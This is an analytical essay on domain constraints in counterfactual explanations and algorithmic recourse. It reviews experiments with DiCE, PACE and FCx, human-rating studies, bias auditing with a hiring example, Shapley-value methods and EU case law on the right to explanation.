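| Permitted combinations of categories | 44.2% | 97.4% | 44.2% | 96.3% |

The single prompt failed mainly by missing rules. For categories, it classified 72.1% of the records correctly. Half the records were valid, so a method that detected 44.2% of violations and raised no false alarms would have exactly the same accuracy, (44.2 + 100)/2 = 72.1. But the tests were built around constraints that people had already identified, so they might not expose a false rule about something else.

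Testing a rule against the table can't correct an error that the table shares. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their check shows only that a rule agrees with the data, not that it is true, and that the rules may encode historical biases. The rule about husbands would pass this check on the six-record table, and a language model trained on older texts might well produce it.

Language models can also suggest which of two variables causes the other when the data don't show it, as is often the case. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* (2026) describes a method that asks a model several times which causal arrows must or cannot exist, keeps the answers that agree, and weighs them against statistical evidence. Repeating the questions can filter out random errors, but not a mistake the model makes every time.

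Another approach derives rules from errors. In *Data Quality Rule Generation with LLMs* (2026), a language model examines a faulty record, identifies the error and proposes a rule that would detect it. The method then filters the proposed rules. A developer could similarly collect impossible counterfactuals and ask a language model for rules to exclude them. This would focus the effort on the gaps that let such counterfactuals through.

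### Missing rules and false rules

A missing rule makes the feasible set too large, and a false one makes it too small. These errors affect each kind of result differently.

| Result | If a true rule is missing | If a rule is false |
|---|---|---|
| A counterfactual | It may be impossible | It may be further away than necessary |
| A proof that no counterfactual exists | It is still correct | It may be wrong |
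| A sufficient reason | It still guarantees the decision but may be too long | It may fail for real people |

Each column assumes that the other rules are correct and complete. The two errors have partly opposite effects, because having too many rules is safer when a result requires finding a record, and having too few is safer when it requires checking every record.

Missing rules are usually easier to notice than false ones. An applicant who is advised to become younger can see the mistake and complain. But when a false rule excludes a reasonable option, the applicant never hears about it and so doesn't know to complain. In the most serious case, a false rule excludes every counterfactual, and the lender would tell the applicant that nothing could change the decision and would appear to have a proof.

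### Testing, softening and reporting the rules

To remedy this, Yu and colleagues suggest testing the rules on new data and discarding those that fail. Suppose a developer has 2,000 rules that each fail for 1% of people, and tests them on 300 new records. Each rule has a 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, chance of passing, so about 98 would remain. Another new record would then break about one rule on average, compared with 20 before the test.

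The new records should come from a different time or place if possible. A held-out part of the same survey reflects the same customs and coding, so it would confirm the rule about husbands. Someone should also check the exceptions before discarding a rule, since a single typing mistake could eliminate a true one.

Another remedy is to make doubtful rules soft, so that a false rule penalizes a real option without removing it. Bobek and colleagues do this with the dependencies in DANCE, which they treat as guides to plausibility instead of causal truths. With thousands of mined rules, however, the penalties can add up. One unusual fact about a household might break 20 related rules, and the combined penalty could exclude the option in practice.

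It therefore makes sense to match the strength of a rule to its source. A rule that follows from a definition, such as one marital status per person, can be hard, while a pattern from the data should usually be soft. *FCx* similarly separates expert rules from relationships found by causal discovery. An applicant's firm limits should also be hard, because Budde and colleagues found that soft preferences didn't stop their program from recommending the changes people had rated as most difficult.

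The third remedy is to report the rules behind each explanation. Nobody will read 2,000 rules, but a person can judge the few that affected one decision. Yu and colleagues find them for a sufficient reason in this way:

1. Check whether the reason guarantees the decision without any rules. If it does, report that no rules were necessary.
2. Otherwise, start with the full list and remove one rule.
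3. If the reason still guarantees the decision, leave that rule out. If not, put it back.
4. Repeat this for every rule and report those that remain.

In the income example, the sufficient reason for the separated man was his relationship and sex. This procedure would report one rule, that men who are "not in family" are separated. A reader who knows any unmarried man living alone can reject the rule. The program can then recalculate the reason without it, which puts marital status back in the explanation.

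The reported list can depend on the order of removal. If a doubtful rule and a reliable one would each be enough, the program keeps whichever it tries to remove second. If it tried to remove the doubtful rules first, it would keep one only when the reliable rules were not enough on their own.

Yu and colleagues note that a similar procedure could work for contrastive explanations. A more direct option for counterfactuals is to run the search again without the mined rules and, if this finds a nearer counterfactual, list the rules it breaks. The owner of the Manhattan condo would then learn that a rule about floor space excluded the larger one-bedroom version, and could ask to see the listing behind the rule.

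## Experiments on ignoring and enforcing constraints

Running a search with and without a rule shows how that rule changes one explanation. Several research groups have made the same comparison across whole datasets, measuring how often a search breaks rules it wasn't given and what is lost when those rules are enforced. Their usual baseline is DiCE, a search that ignores such rules.

### Denial constraints on four datasets

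Asael and colleagues tested DiCE alone and with their correction step, which moves each proposal to the nearest record that satisfies the denial constraints. They used the Adult data, a larger census dataset, New York housing listings and artificial tax records. For each dataset, they trained a small neural network, requested five counterfactuals for each of ten records, and averaged the results over ten runs. The table shows the results for DiCE alone, since no counterfactual violated a constraint with the correction step.

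| Dataset | Constraints | Counterfactuals that broke at least one | Average number broken | Average number of existing records in conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 6 | 100% | 4.16 | 779 |
| Housing | 9 | 97.1% | 0.71 | 22 |
| Tax | 8 | 100% | 4.16 | 2,327 |
| Larger census | 200 | 55.9% | 22.18 | 722 |

The housing average of 0.71 broken constraints per counterfactual is too low to include every broken constraint. If 97.1% of counterfactuals broke at least one, the average must be at least 0.97. The paper also reports an average of 0.33 broken one-record constraints, so the 0.71 may count only two-record constraints.

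In the larger census dataset, the violations were concentrated in 55.9% of the counterfactuals, which broke an average of about 40 of the 200 constraints tested. Those 200 were only a sample of the mined constraints, so testing against the complete list could have raised the 55.9% but not lowered it.

In the tax data, a single counterfactual can conflict with thousands of records. One constraint requires any two people in the same state to have the same child exemption if both have children or neither does. A counterfactual that changes only a person's exemption therefore conflicts with the record of everyone else in that person's group.

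Asael and colleagues also used the Adult dataset to test four methods meant to produce plausible records, including C-CHVAE. They ran each method on ten decisions and obtained counterfactuals in 30 of the 40 attempts. Every counterfactual with valid categories and data types broke at least one rule. The averages ranged from 3.5 to 4.1 broken rules per counterfactual, hardly better than DiCE.

This supports the argument that a record can look typical and still break a rule, although 30 counterfactuals is a small sample. It also raises doubts about the rules, because if typical-looking records break about four of the six, some real people missing from the dataset may break them too. Asael and colleagues could have checked this by mining the rules from part of the data and testing them on the rest, but they report no such test.

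### What compliance cost

The next table compares the corrected counterfactuals with DiCE's. The two middle columns measure diversity, one using the determinant that both programs are designed to increase and the other using the average distance between the counterfactuals in a set.

| Dataset | Distance from the original | Diversity: determinant | Diversity: average distance | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
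| Adult | Less than 10% further | 1.7% lower | 26% lower | 10.5 times as long |
| Housing | 36–45% nearer | 7% lower | 45% lower | 2.9 times as long |
| Tax | Less than 10% further | 0.6% lower | 3% lower | Not given separately |
| Larger census | Up to 31% further | The same | 2% higher | 6.9 times as long |

The running times are for the version that prepares the constraints in advance. On the larger census dataset, this preparation took an hour and 43 minutes, after which a search took about five minutes.

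Enforcing the rules could bring the housing counterfactuals closer to the original records because DiCE doesn't always find the nearest counterfactual, partly because it also tries to spread its suggestions out. Rules can never bring the nearest counterfactual itself closer, since any record that satisfies them was also available to the search without them. Asael and colleagues explain that DiCE overshot into regions that the rules forbid, and the correction step pulled its proposals back. The counterfactuals in each set also ended up much closer to one another.

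The determinant barely changes with this loss of variety, because it is already close to its maximum of 1 when the counterfactuals are about 20 apart. The loss of diversity on the housing data is therefore 7% or 45%, depending on the measure.

A simpler way to obey the rules is to return the nearest real record with the same immutable features. Asael and colleagues compared this with their correction step. On the three datasets with immutable features, the simpler method found no suitable record in 10–20% of cases. When it did find one, the record was 63–197% further from DiCE's proposal than the solver's result.

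### PACE and the people left without a counterfactual

Iakovets and colleagues tested PACE on 1,000 Adult records held out from their classifier's training data. The classifier used five features and was right 82% of the time. Besides its rules on age, education and occupation, PACE kept sex fixed and changed weekly hours by no more than ten. It began with single changes and tried larger combinations only if no single change worked.

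The researchers ran the official version of DiCE but wrote simplified versions of three other methods: C-CHVAE, the original search by Wachter and colleagues, and VCNet, a neural network that generates counterfactuals. The results for these three are therefore weak evidence about the original programs.

| Method | Reversed the prediction | Counterfactuals that obeyed the rules | Both, as a share of all records |
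|---|---|---|---|
| PACE | 24.0% | 100% | 24.0% |
| VCNet, simplified | 32.5% | 45.2% | 14.6% |
| C-CHVAE, simplified | 53.1% | 17.1% | 9.1% |
| DiCE | 74.2% | 4.2% | 3.1% |
| Random search | 77.8% | 2.7% | 2.1% |
| Wachter and colleagues' search, simplified | 13.1% | 0.8% | 0.1% |

PACE produced the most counterfactuals that obeyed the rules, but it found none for 76% of the records. DiCE found a counterfactual for most records, but few of its counterfactuals obeyed the rules. The definition of success counts a changed prediction in either direction, so it would include a counterfactual that moved someone from high to low predicted income.

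PACE's success rate depends heavily on how strict the rules are. In a follow-up test, the researchers allowed longer moves between education levels and between occupations, then searched all the permitted records.

| Longest permitted move | Average number of permitted records | Predictions reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 57 | 24.0% |
| 2 steps | 185 | 41.3% |
| 3 steps | 330 | 49.3% |
| 6 steps | 925 | 82.7% |

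Someone for whom PACE finds no option under the first set of rules may therefore have one under the second. A two-step move, such as from a master's degree to a doctorate, could be realistic.

DiCE's 4.2% is also partly due to how the researchers used it. They counted the suggestions it made, without requesting more when one broke a rule. In another test, on 200 records, a random search proposed up to 500 changes per record, and the researchers discarded those that broke the rules. Only 10.8% of the proposals obeyed the rules, but these were enough to reverse 22.0% of the predictions, about three-quarters of PACE's 29.5%.

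Enforcing constraints moved the counterfactuals of Asael and colleagues somewhat farther from the original inputs, whereas PACE found no counterfactual for most people. Different kinds of constraint can explain this. Denial constraints limit which records can exist, so the search can often avoid forbidden records by making a larger change. PACE's rules limit the size of the change itself, so its search does not have that option.

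### FCx and the age rule

*FCx* reports results for three census datasets (Adult, Folktables and a collection of US census records from 1994 and 1995) and a dataset of law students. The researchers used 80% of each dataset for training, 10% for tuning and 10% for testing. For the census datasets, the simple rule was that age may not fall, and the combined rule added that age must rise with education. For the law students, the simple rule concerned the LSAT entrance exam score, and the combined rule linked that score to the rank of the law school. The researchers trained a separate version of FCx for each rule.

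| Dataset | FCx: simple rule | DiCE: simple rule | FCx: combined rule | DiCE: combined rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 74.9% | 11.7% | 82.9% | 11.5% |
| Census, 1994–95 | 94.0% | 93.5% | 90.8% | 88.4% |
| Law students | 93.3% | 85.5% | 94.6% | 24.2% |
| Folktables | 91.0% | 8.0% | 84.3% | 10.0% |

According to the paper's abstract, feasibility is guaranteed, but FCx learns the rules through penalties, and some of its counterfactuals broke them on every dataset. On the 1994–95 records, FCx followed the rule barely more often than DiCE, which was not given the rule. C-CHVAE had the highest compliance on those records, at 98.9%, but it reversed only 48.4% of the predictions, while FCx reversed all of them.

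DiCE's scores for the age rule are hard to interpret. They range from 8.0% to 93.5%, although the rule and the program were the same. On Folktables, DiCE changed an average of 1.5 features per record, yet 92% of its counterfactuals broke the age rule, so nearly all of them must have lowered age. The researchers had converted ages to a scale from 0 to 1, and the test may have counted any tiny differences left by the conversion as violations, but the paper doesn't discuss this possibility. DiCE can also hold features fixed, and holding age fixed would have prevented the violations.

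FCx's other penalty, which uses relationships found by causal discovery, raised compliance with the combined rule by 13.1 percentage points on Folktables and by 2.1 to 2.7 points on the other datasets. However, varying a setting of the causal discovery step changed compliance with a standard deviation of 2.6 to 3.8 points, and only the gain on Folktables is clearly larger than that.

### What a violation rate measures

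All three papers tested DiCE and a version of C-CHVAE on Adult, but each used different rules. The table shows, for each paper, the share of counterfactuals that obeyed that paper's rules.

| Rules | DiCE | C-CHVAE |
|---|---|---|
| Six denial constraints (Asael and colleagues) | 0% | 0% |
| Limits on each change (Iakovets and colleagues) | 4.2% | 17.1% |
| Age may not fall (*FCx*) | 11.7% | 48.0% |

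The experiments also used different features, classifiers and settings, so the rules don't explain the whole difference. Each figure is the share of counterfactuals that satisfy a particular list of rules, not the share that are impossible in real life.

For the same reason, a perfect score means little when a method enforces the rules that researchers use to judge it. For example, PACE satisfies all of its own rules but would break the combined *FCx* rule whenever it suggested more education. It would be fairer to test each method against reasonable rules it was not given. People who know the field could write those rules without seeing the counterfactuals.

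These tests also apply the same limits to everyone with the same record. Budde and colleagues found that adding individual limits can reveal differences between social groups in how much effort the suggested changes take and how plausible they are. A test without those limits could make a method look equally useful to everyone when it isn't.

*Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) points out that researchers cannot estimate people's preferences from historical data in these settings. A loan record may include an applicant's income and occupation, but not which changes they would be willing to make.

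Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, propose measuring advice by its results:

usefulness = average of (whether the person follows the advice × the benefit if they do)

Suppose one piece of advice always leads to approval but only 10% of people follow it, while another works half the time and 50% follow it. If approval is worth the same to everyone, the first has a usefulness of 0.10 and the second 0.25. Violation rates don't measure how many people follow the advice or how often it works. A permitted change may be too difficult for most people, and someone who makes it may still be refused if the lender has updated its classifier.

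### Learning from the closest counterfactual

Studies with people can test whether constraints make counterfactuals more helpful or convincing. In *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022) expected plausible counterfactuals to help people learn how a model works, and tested this with an online game in which players feed a group of aliens.

In each of 12 rounds, players chose how many leaves of each of five plants to serve, and the group then grew or shrank. Only three of the plants mattered. More of plant 2 made the group grow faster, but only if the meal also contained one or two leaves of plant 4 or at least four leaves of plant 5. Players didn't know this, but after every second round the game showed them which choices would have produced better results.

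One group of players saw the closest counterfactuals, while the other saw only combinations that appeared in the model's training data, which the researchers called plausible. They recruited 100 people and analysed the results of 74, after excluding those who rushed, failed attention checks or kept giving the same answers.

The players who saw the closest counterfactuals had significantly larger groups of aliens in the last two rounds, although the average difference over all 12 rounds was not significant. Each round multiplied the existing number of aliens, so the final gap may also reflect better choices in earlier rounds.

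It is less clear what the players understood. Neither group was significantly better than the other at identifying which plants mattered. Both groups picked out the irrelevant plants better than chance, but only the players who saw plausible counterfactuals did so for the relevant ones. The groups gave similar ratings for how useful and understandable the feedback was.

Kuhl and colleagues suggest that smaller changes were easier to learn from, and that near misses may have motivated players to improve. They also point out that players did not already know what aliens eat, so a common combination would not have seemed more realistic to them than a rare one.

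The game's design limits what the study can show about domain rules. The researchers created data with every possible combination of plants, then trained the model on a small sample. A combination could therefore be missing from the training data by chance, even though players could have served it. The study tested the effect of restricting counterfactuals to known examples in a game where every meal was possible. It did not test whether people learn more from a counterfactual that makes them younger than from one that obeys the age rule.

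### How people rate feasibility and consistency

People do object to impossible changes when they judge counterfactuals as advice. For *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2024), Domnich, Välja and colleagues wrote 30 short scenarios using the output of programs that generate counterfactuals, sometimes altering it to widen the range of good and bad suggestions. Some scenarios changed a person's age or lowered their level of education. Others changed two related features, such as hours of study and average grade, in conflicting directions. An online panel of 206 people rated each scenario for overall satisfaction and seven other qualities.

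Of these qualities, feasibility (whether the suggested actions are practical and realistic) is close to a transition constraint. Consistency (whether the parts of the explanation avoid contradicting one another) is closer to a static constraint.

In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*, Domnich, Veski and colleagues (2025) used linear regression on ratings from the 196 people who passed the quality checks to estimate how much satisfaction rises with each quality when the others stay the same. The table shows three of the qualities, all rated from 1 to 6. Trust means the belief that the suggested changes would bring about the desired result.

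| Quality | Rise in satisfaction for each extra point |
|---|---|
| Trust | 0.36 |
| Feasibility | 0.36 |
| Consistency | 0.07 |

Together, the seven qualities explained about 76% of the variation in satisfaction. Without feasibility and trust, the other five explained 58%, and the estimate for consistency rose from 0.07 to 0.32. So consistency matters despite its low estimate in the full analysis. People who found a scenario contradictory probably also doubted that it was feasible or would work, and the full analysis attributes most of the shared effect to those two qualities.

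The wording of the questions probably strengthened the result for feasibility. The researchers measured satisfaction by asking whether the scenario effectively explains "how to reach a different outcome", which favours useful advice over an accurate account of how the classifier works. They also treated a high feasibility rating for a change of birthplace as a warning sign when deciding whom to exclude. They removed only ten people, all of whom had also failed other checks, so this probably had little effect.

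The same person also rated every quality of a scenario, so a good or bad overall impression could have influenced all the answers. The results show that scenarios rated as feasible also tend to be rated as satisfying. To find out whether a constraint increases satisfaction, researchers would have to show similar people the results of the same search with and without that constraint.

### Computed measures and human ratings

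*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) compared human ratings of counterfactuals with computed measures. The researchers used a program to generate counterfactuals about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease, and selected 85 for the study. Each of 167 people rated 12 of these counterfactuals for plausibility, satisfaction and three other qualities. The researchers then calculated seven measures for each counterfactual, including the number of changes and the distance to the five nearest training records.

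Across all 85 counterfactuals, the combined human rating had almost no correlation with distance to the training records or with any other measure except one. That measure, which compares distance to records with the new label against distance to records with other labels, had a correlation of 0.31, where 1 would be a perfect match. Some correlations were stronger within individual datasets, but some of these were positive and others negative.

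Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people preferred fewer and smaller changes for mushrooms. That conclusion depends on how they coded the ratings. The scale ran from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no", so a lower number was better. They don't mention reversing the scale before calculating the correlations. If they didn't, people preferred larger changes. The overall finding of weak correlations holds either way.

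The study may also underestimate the value of closeness to the data. The program that generated the counterfactuals already moved them towards typical records, so there may have been few very unusual ones for people to reject. With 25 to 30 counterfactuals per dataset, the researchers could reliably detect only strong correlations.

### Why the findings differ

The feasibility ratings and the weak correlations are compatible because they concern different things. The ratings record whether a person judges a change to be realistic, while distance to the training records estimates how typical the result is. People can care about feasibility even if this distance measures it badly. For example, lowering someone's age by ten years may produce a typical record, even though nobody can become younger.

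Players in the game used counterfactuals to learn the rules of an unfamiliar world, and the researchers measured how well they played, whereas participants in the scenario survey judged advice about familiar matters such as education and income. Even in the game, better performance didn't come with higher ratings. Domnich and colleagues cite an earlier study in which counterfactuals improved people's understanding without reliably increasing their trust, and another in which satisfaction and trust rose but accuracy did not.

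People seem to agree on feasibility well enough for researchers to compare methods. In *An Actionability Assessment Tool for Explainable AI* (2024), one group of participants rated explanations with a questionnaire, another chose between two at a time, and the two groups' judgments matched. But in Liedeker and colleagues' study, individuals agreed little with one another, and averages over about 24 people were only somewhat more consistent.

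General limits on which features may change are not enough to make advice seem reasonable. *Low-Cost Algorithmic Recourse for Users With Uncertain Cost Functions* (2021) describes a test with 100 records from the Adult dataset, to which the researchers added invented preferences. Human judges imagined being each person and considered two suggestions. They found 60% of the suggestions reasonable when the program allowed for differing preferences, compared with 33% for an earlier method, Actionable Recourse. These ratings reflect the judges' guesses about what someone else would accept.

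### From stated willingness to action

None of these studies followed refused applicants to see whether they acted on a counterfactual and later got a better decision. Kenny and colleagues' test of recourse advice uses an earlier study by Tominaga and colleagues, who asked people how willing they would be to act on a plan. Willingness is closer to behaviour than satisfaction is, but people often don't do what they say they will.

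Kenny and colleagues also tested whether language models could replace human participants in such studies. They gave 14 models versions of five earlier experiments and compared the models' rankings of the explanations with people's. Using models this way could help researchers choose which explanations to test with people, but predicting people's stated willingness to act doesn't establish who would actually do so.

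A lender could collect the missing evidence by randomly giving some refused applicants the nearest counterfactual and others the nearest one that satisfies a published set of rules. It would record who made the suggested changes, who applied again and who was approved. Applicants for whom the constrained search found no counterfactual would have to stay in the comparison, because leaving out the hardest cases would make the constrained method look better than it is.

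## Whether an explanation should be confined to possible changes

A trial that counts approvals would measure how well counterfactuals help people get a better decision. Wachter and colleagues also wanted explanations to help people understand a decision and contest it. A constraint that serves one of these aims can work against another.

The argument for leaving out impossible changes is short:

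1. Explanations exist to guide people.
2. A change that nobody can make guides nobody.
3. Explanations should therefore leave out such changes.

### The premises and the purposes of explanation

The first premise has some support. Amgoud and Cooper cite Byrne's argument that people affected by decisions often prefer explanations that show how they could achieve a better outcome. But this preference doesn't show that advice is the only purpose of an explanation. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, distinguish a practical reason for explaining decisions, that people need information to act, from a moral one, that they deserve to know what counted against them. An applicant who will never apply for another loan has no use for advice but may still deserve to know why the lender refused them.

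Understanding a decision doesn't require a possible change either. Wachter and colleagues treat a counterfactual as a statement about how the system represents the world, which need not match reality. On this view, "the lender would have approved the loan if you had been ten years younger" can be a correct explanation, even though nobody can follow it as an instruction.

The second premise is true only if guidance means a list of changes to make. An applicant who learns that they were refused because of their age can't become younger, but they can stop trying to increase their savings, apply to another lender or complain. The premise is much stronger for contradictory records. If a lender tells an applicant that it would have approved someone who was both employed and retired, the applicant learns nothing they could act on and has little basis for a complaint.

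Even if both premises were true, the conclusion would also require assuming that an explanation has room only for guidance. A lender that can send one counterfactual can usually send two, so it would need another reason to leave one out, such as the risk of confusing people.

### Mary and the frozen feature

In an example from Bertossi, Mary applies to a moving company that uses a classifier to make hiring decisions. Her record lists her as able to lift heavy weights, female, 160 pounds, six feet tall and 28 years old. The classifier rejects her, but it would accept the same record with "female" changed to "male".

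Bertossi notes that a search could keep her gender fixed and change other features, but doesn't say what it would find. Suppose the classifier accepts people who can lift heavy weights and are either male or weigh at least 180 pounds. Two single changes would then reverse the decision:

| Counterfactual | Permitted if gender is fixed? | What Mary could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Male, 160 pounds | No | Contest the decision |
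| Female, 180 pounds | Yes | Gain 20 pounds and apply again |

An explanation that holds her gender fixed gives her the only change she could make to get this job, but it also misleads her. She would probably assume that the company has a minimum weight for everyone, when the classifier applies it only to women. Barocas and colleagues warn that counterfactuals focusing on the easiest changes might conceal that a decision depended largely on a trait such as race, and that people might wrongly believe they could have controlled the outcome.

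If the classifier accepted only men, a search with gender fixed would find no counterfactual. Mary would learn that no change could help her, but not that she was rejected because of her gender.

Advice for Mary would keep her gender fixed and change her other features, but people who look for discrimination need to do the reverse. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) divides an applicant's features into merits, such as skills and experience, and protected attributes with their close proxies. Its audit keeps the merits fixed, sets the protected attributes and proxies to the values of a privileged group, and runs the hiring software again. If the decision changes, the original counts as biased, and if a rejected applicant would now advance, it also counts as harmful to that applicant.

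An audit also depends on which features the auditors consider legitimate requirements, which software alone can't determine. Suppose a different classifier for movers ignores gender and requires everyone to weigh at least 180 pounds. If the auditors consider weight a legitimate requirement, they change only Mary's gender, the decision stays the same, and they find no bias. If they consider it a proxy for gender, they also raise her weight to a typical man's 190 pounds, the decision changes, and they find bias.

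### Freezing a feature and excluding a contradiction

The altered version of Mary's record describes an ordinary man, and the company may well have hired men like him. Only a transition constraint would exclude this record. The rule against married four-year-olds, by contrast, excludes a record that describes nobody. The objection about discrimination is therefore strongest against freezing features, and a ban on contradictory records usually hides much less discrimination.

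Banning inconsistent combinations of values can improve an audit. Suppose an auditor changes a husband's sex to "female" but leaves his relationship as "husband", in a dataset that records married women as wives. The classifier's response to this odd record is weak evidence of how it treats women. Changing "husband" to "wife" at the same time gives a fairer comparison.

Still, a rule about which records can exist may itself contain the unequal treatment. One of Bertossi's rules counts men as able to lift heavy weights if they weigh more than 100 pounds and are under 70. Mary's record already lists her as able to lift, so the rule doesn't affect her. If it listed her as unable to, changing only her gender would break the rule, so a program that enforces the rule would change her lifting ability too. The explanation would list both changes, and the company could claim that it had rejected her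 for her lifting ability. Yet a man of her age and weight would have received that qualification automatically. Auditors who use constraints should therefore check those that mention a protected trait, even if they look like plain facts.

### Behaviour on records that cannot occur

Another objection is that the classifier's response to an impossible record is still a fact about the classifier, and a developer looking for faults may want to know it. Gorji and Rubin, by contrast, assume that records that break a constraint "are not possible and can be ignored", since they won't appear in the training or test data. If such records never reach the classifier, its responses to them don't affect any real decisions.

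This reply doesn't cover Mary. The classifier has probably decided the cases of many real men with her qualifications, even though she could do nothing to become one of them.

The reply also depends on what the software accepts as input. A combination may be impossible for a person but easy to enter on a form. The linear classifier described earlier approves anyone recorded as both employed and retired. If the lender's form lets people tick both boxes, a careless or dishonest applicant can get the loan. The developer would have found this flaw by running a counterfactual search without constraints. But sending the same counterfactual to refused applicants would show them how to cheat.

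A lender can make the reply true by checking every application against the constraints before classifying it. The checks and the explanations must use the same rules. If the explanation program excludes a combination that the form allows, nobody who relies on its explanations will see the weakness.

Constraints can also stop being true. In Gorji and Rubin's example, Knowledge Representation (KR) is enough to guarantee an interview because of the university's course requirements. Suppose the university drops the rule that everyone must take Probability or Logic, and lets students take Artificial Intelligence (AI) without Probability. A student could then take only KR and AI, and the company's classifier would reject this student because none of its three accepted combinations applies. The explanation would then be false even though the classifier had not changed. A developer who had examined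 the excluded records would have known this in advance.

### True to the model or true to the data

Researchers have had a similar debate about Shapley values, the game-theory scores on which SHAP is based. To calculate them, one reveals an applicant's features one at a time and records how much the model's expected output changes at each step. A feature's score is the average of these changes over all possible orders. Researchers disagree over what to assume about the features not yet revealed.

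The observational method estimates missing feature values from the known ones, using the correlations in the data. The interventional method ignores those correlations, so it may test the model on combinations of values that never occur. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that neither method is right in general.

For example, suppose income and education both have an average of 0, and an applicant has a value of 1 for each. The model's output equals income and ignores education. The two features are correlated, so knowing only that education is 1 raises the expected income from 0 to 0.8.

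| Method | Income: revealed first | Income: revealed second | Income: score | Education: revealed first | Education: revealed second | Education: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Observational | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 |

The interventional scores are true to the model because they give education no credit, while the observational scores are true to the data because they reflect the information education carries about income.

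Chen and colleagues tested both methods on loans from LendingClub, an online lending company. They trained a model to predict defaults and ranked each applicant's features by score. They then replaced the values of up to ten features with average values, in order of rank, and measured the change in predicted risk. Predicted risk fell far more with the interventional ranking, because the observational ranking credited features that the model used little or not at all.

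The goal of their other test was to learn about the world. They took real measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. Their model tended to pick a few genes from each correlated group and ignore the rest. The observational scores spread the credit across each group and identified more of the 40 genes. A model that itself spread weight across correlated genes largely removed the need for these scores. That model trained in seconds, whereas preparing the observational calculation took six hours.

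Chen and colleagues conclude that a refused loan applicant needs an explanation that is true to the model. Their loan test let applicants move any feature to its average, whether or not a real person could do so. The test identified the features that drive the model, but it didn't measure whether anyone could follow the advice. The conclusion therefore doesn't count against constraints, which are supposed to help people such as loan applicants. An applicant needs a change that they can make and that affects the model's decision.

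A constrained counterfactual can meet both requirements if the program uses the actual classifier to check its label. The explanation is then true to the model, although it leaves out other changes that would have worked. Constrained sufficient reasons can depart further from the model. In the earlier example of a student with 20 modules, one classifier counted only the modules passed, yet the reason that remained after Cooper and Amgoud's test was a feature that this classifier never used.

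Neither method is always better for finding discrimination. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index. The observational method still assigned importance to body mass index because it is correlated with the other features. They suggest using this property to detect a model that relies on a sensitive trait indirectly. If the moving company deleted gender from its records but kept weight and height, changing Mary's gender would not affect the classifier's decision. An observational score for gender could still reveal a connection, although it wouldn't show whether the company had a good reason to use weight. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) compares the two methods in a test for equal treatment using US census data and describes the choice between them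 as still "a source of controversy".

### Who chooses the reasons

Constraints also determine which reasons an applicant can receive, and the company that made the decision usually writes them. If a lender wants to avoid mentioning age, it can declare age immutable. The explanation will still be true, and the constraint will seem reasonable because applicants can't change their age.

Barocas and colleagues make this objection about partial explanations in general. In their example, a lender might tell an applicant that a higher income would get them a loan, without mentioning that this loan has a high interest rate. Qualifying for a lower rate might require paying off debt instead. The lender could base its explanation on the loan that suits the applicant or the one that earns the lender the most money, and the applicant might not realize there was a choice.

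Dropping the constraints would not remove this power, because someone still has to choose the distance measure. Barocas and colleagues point out that a year in the same job might be equivalent to $5,000 of income in one lender's data and $10,000 in another's. The two lenders could then give the same applicant different advice. The objection therefore supports outside checks on the whole method more than it supports searching without constraints.

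Barocas and colleagues want the law to require companies, at a minimum, to disclose how they generate explanations. This would include publishing the constraints, which would help people spot a false rule but wouldn't tell Mary whether her gender had mattered. If the company published the rule "gender may not change", she would learn only that the search had kept her gender fixed.

The company could therefore give Mary two explanations, one with the constraints and one without. In the example, this would work if the unconstrained explanation changed her gender, but it might not. Suppose the distance measure counts a change of category as 1 and divides changes in weight by 25 pounds. Gaining 20 pounds then has a distance of 0.8, so the nearest counterfactual is still the heavier woman. Both explanations would be that Mary needs to gain weight, and neither would mention her gender. In other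 cases, the unconstrained search might return a contradictory record that is no use as evidence.

A direct test of the protected traits would be a better addition to the advice. The program would change Mary's gender, adjust any features that must change with it, keep her qualifications the same and report the new decision. It should label the result as a test so that nobody mistakes it for a recommendation. The company would still choose which features count as qualifications, so it should publish that choice.

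Companies might resist the test because it could produce evidence against them and because, as Barocas and colleagues warn, showing people many explanations may reveal enough to reconstruct the model. Two explanations per person reveal less than a tool that lets people try any change, but applicants could pool their results. A regulator or independent auditor could run the test instead, without publishing the model. Barocas and colleagues also suggest a fiduciary duty, like a lawyer's to a client, which would legally require companies to give explanations that serve the applicant's best interests.

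### What the law requires

European data protection law emphasizes contesting decisions more than the argument for confinement does. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice considered the case of a woman who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because an automated credit assessment had found that she could not afford it. The credit company later gave her information suggesting that she had very good credit, which didn't match that assessment.

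The court held that people have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. When a decision is fully automated, the main purpose of this right is to let people express their view and contest the decision. They must be able to understand which of their personal data the company used. A complex formula is not enough, because most people could not understand it.

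The judgment also leaves room for counterfactuals. The court said that the Austrian court could accept an explanation as clear enough if it told the woman how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result. It referred to the data the company took into account and did not require that she be able to change them. A counterfactual about age or sex would fit this wording. If Mary's case came under the same law, an explanation that mentioned only her weight would be hard to reconcile with her right to know which of her data the company had used.

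Companies can't avoid the duty simply by calling their methods trade secrets. They must give the information they want to protect to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests. The authority or court could therefore examine a list of constraints that a company refuses to publish.

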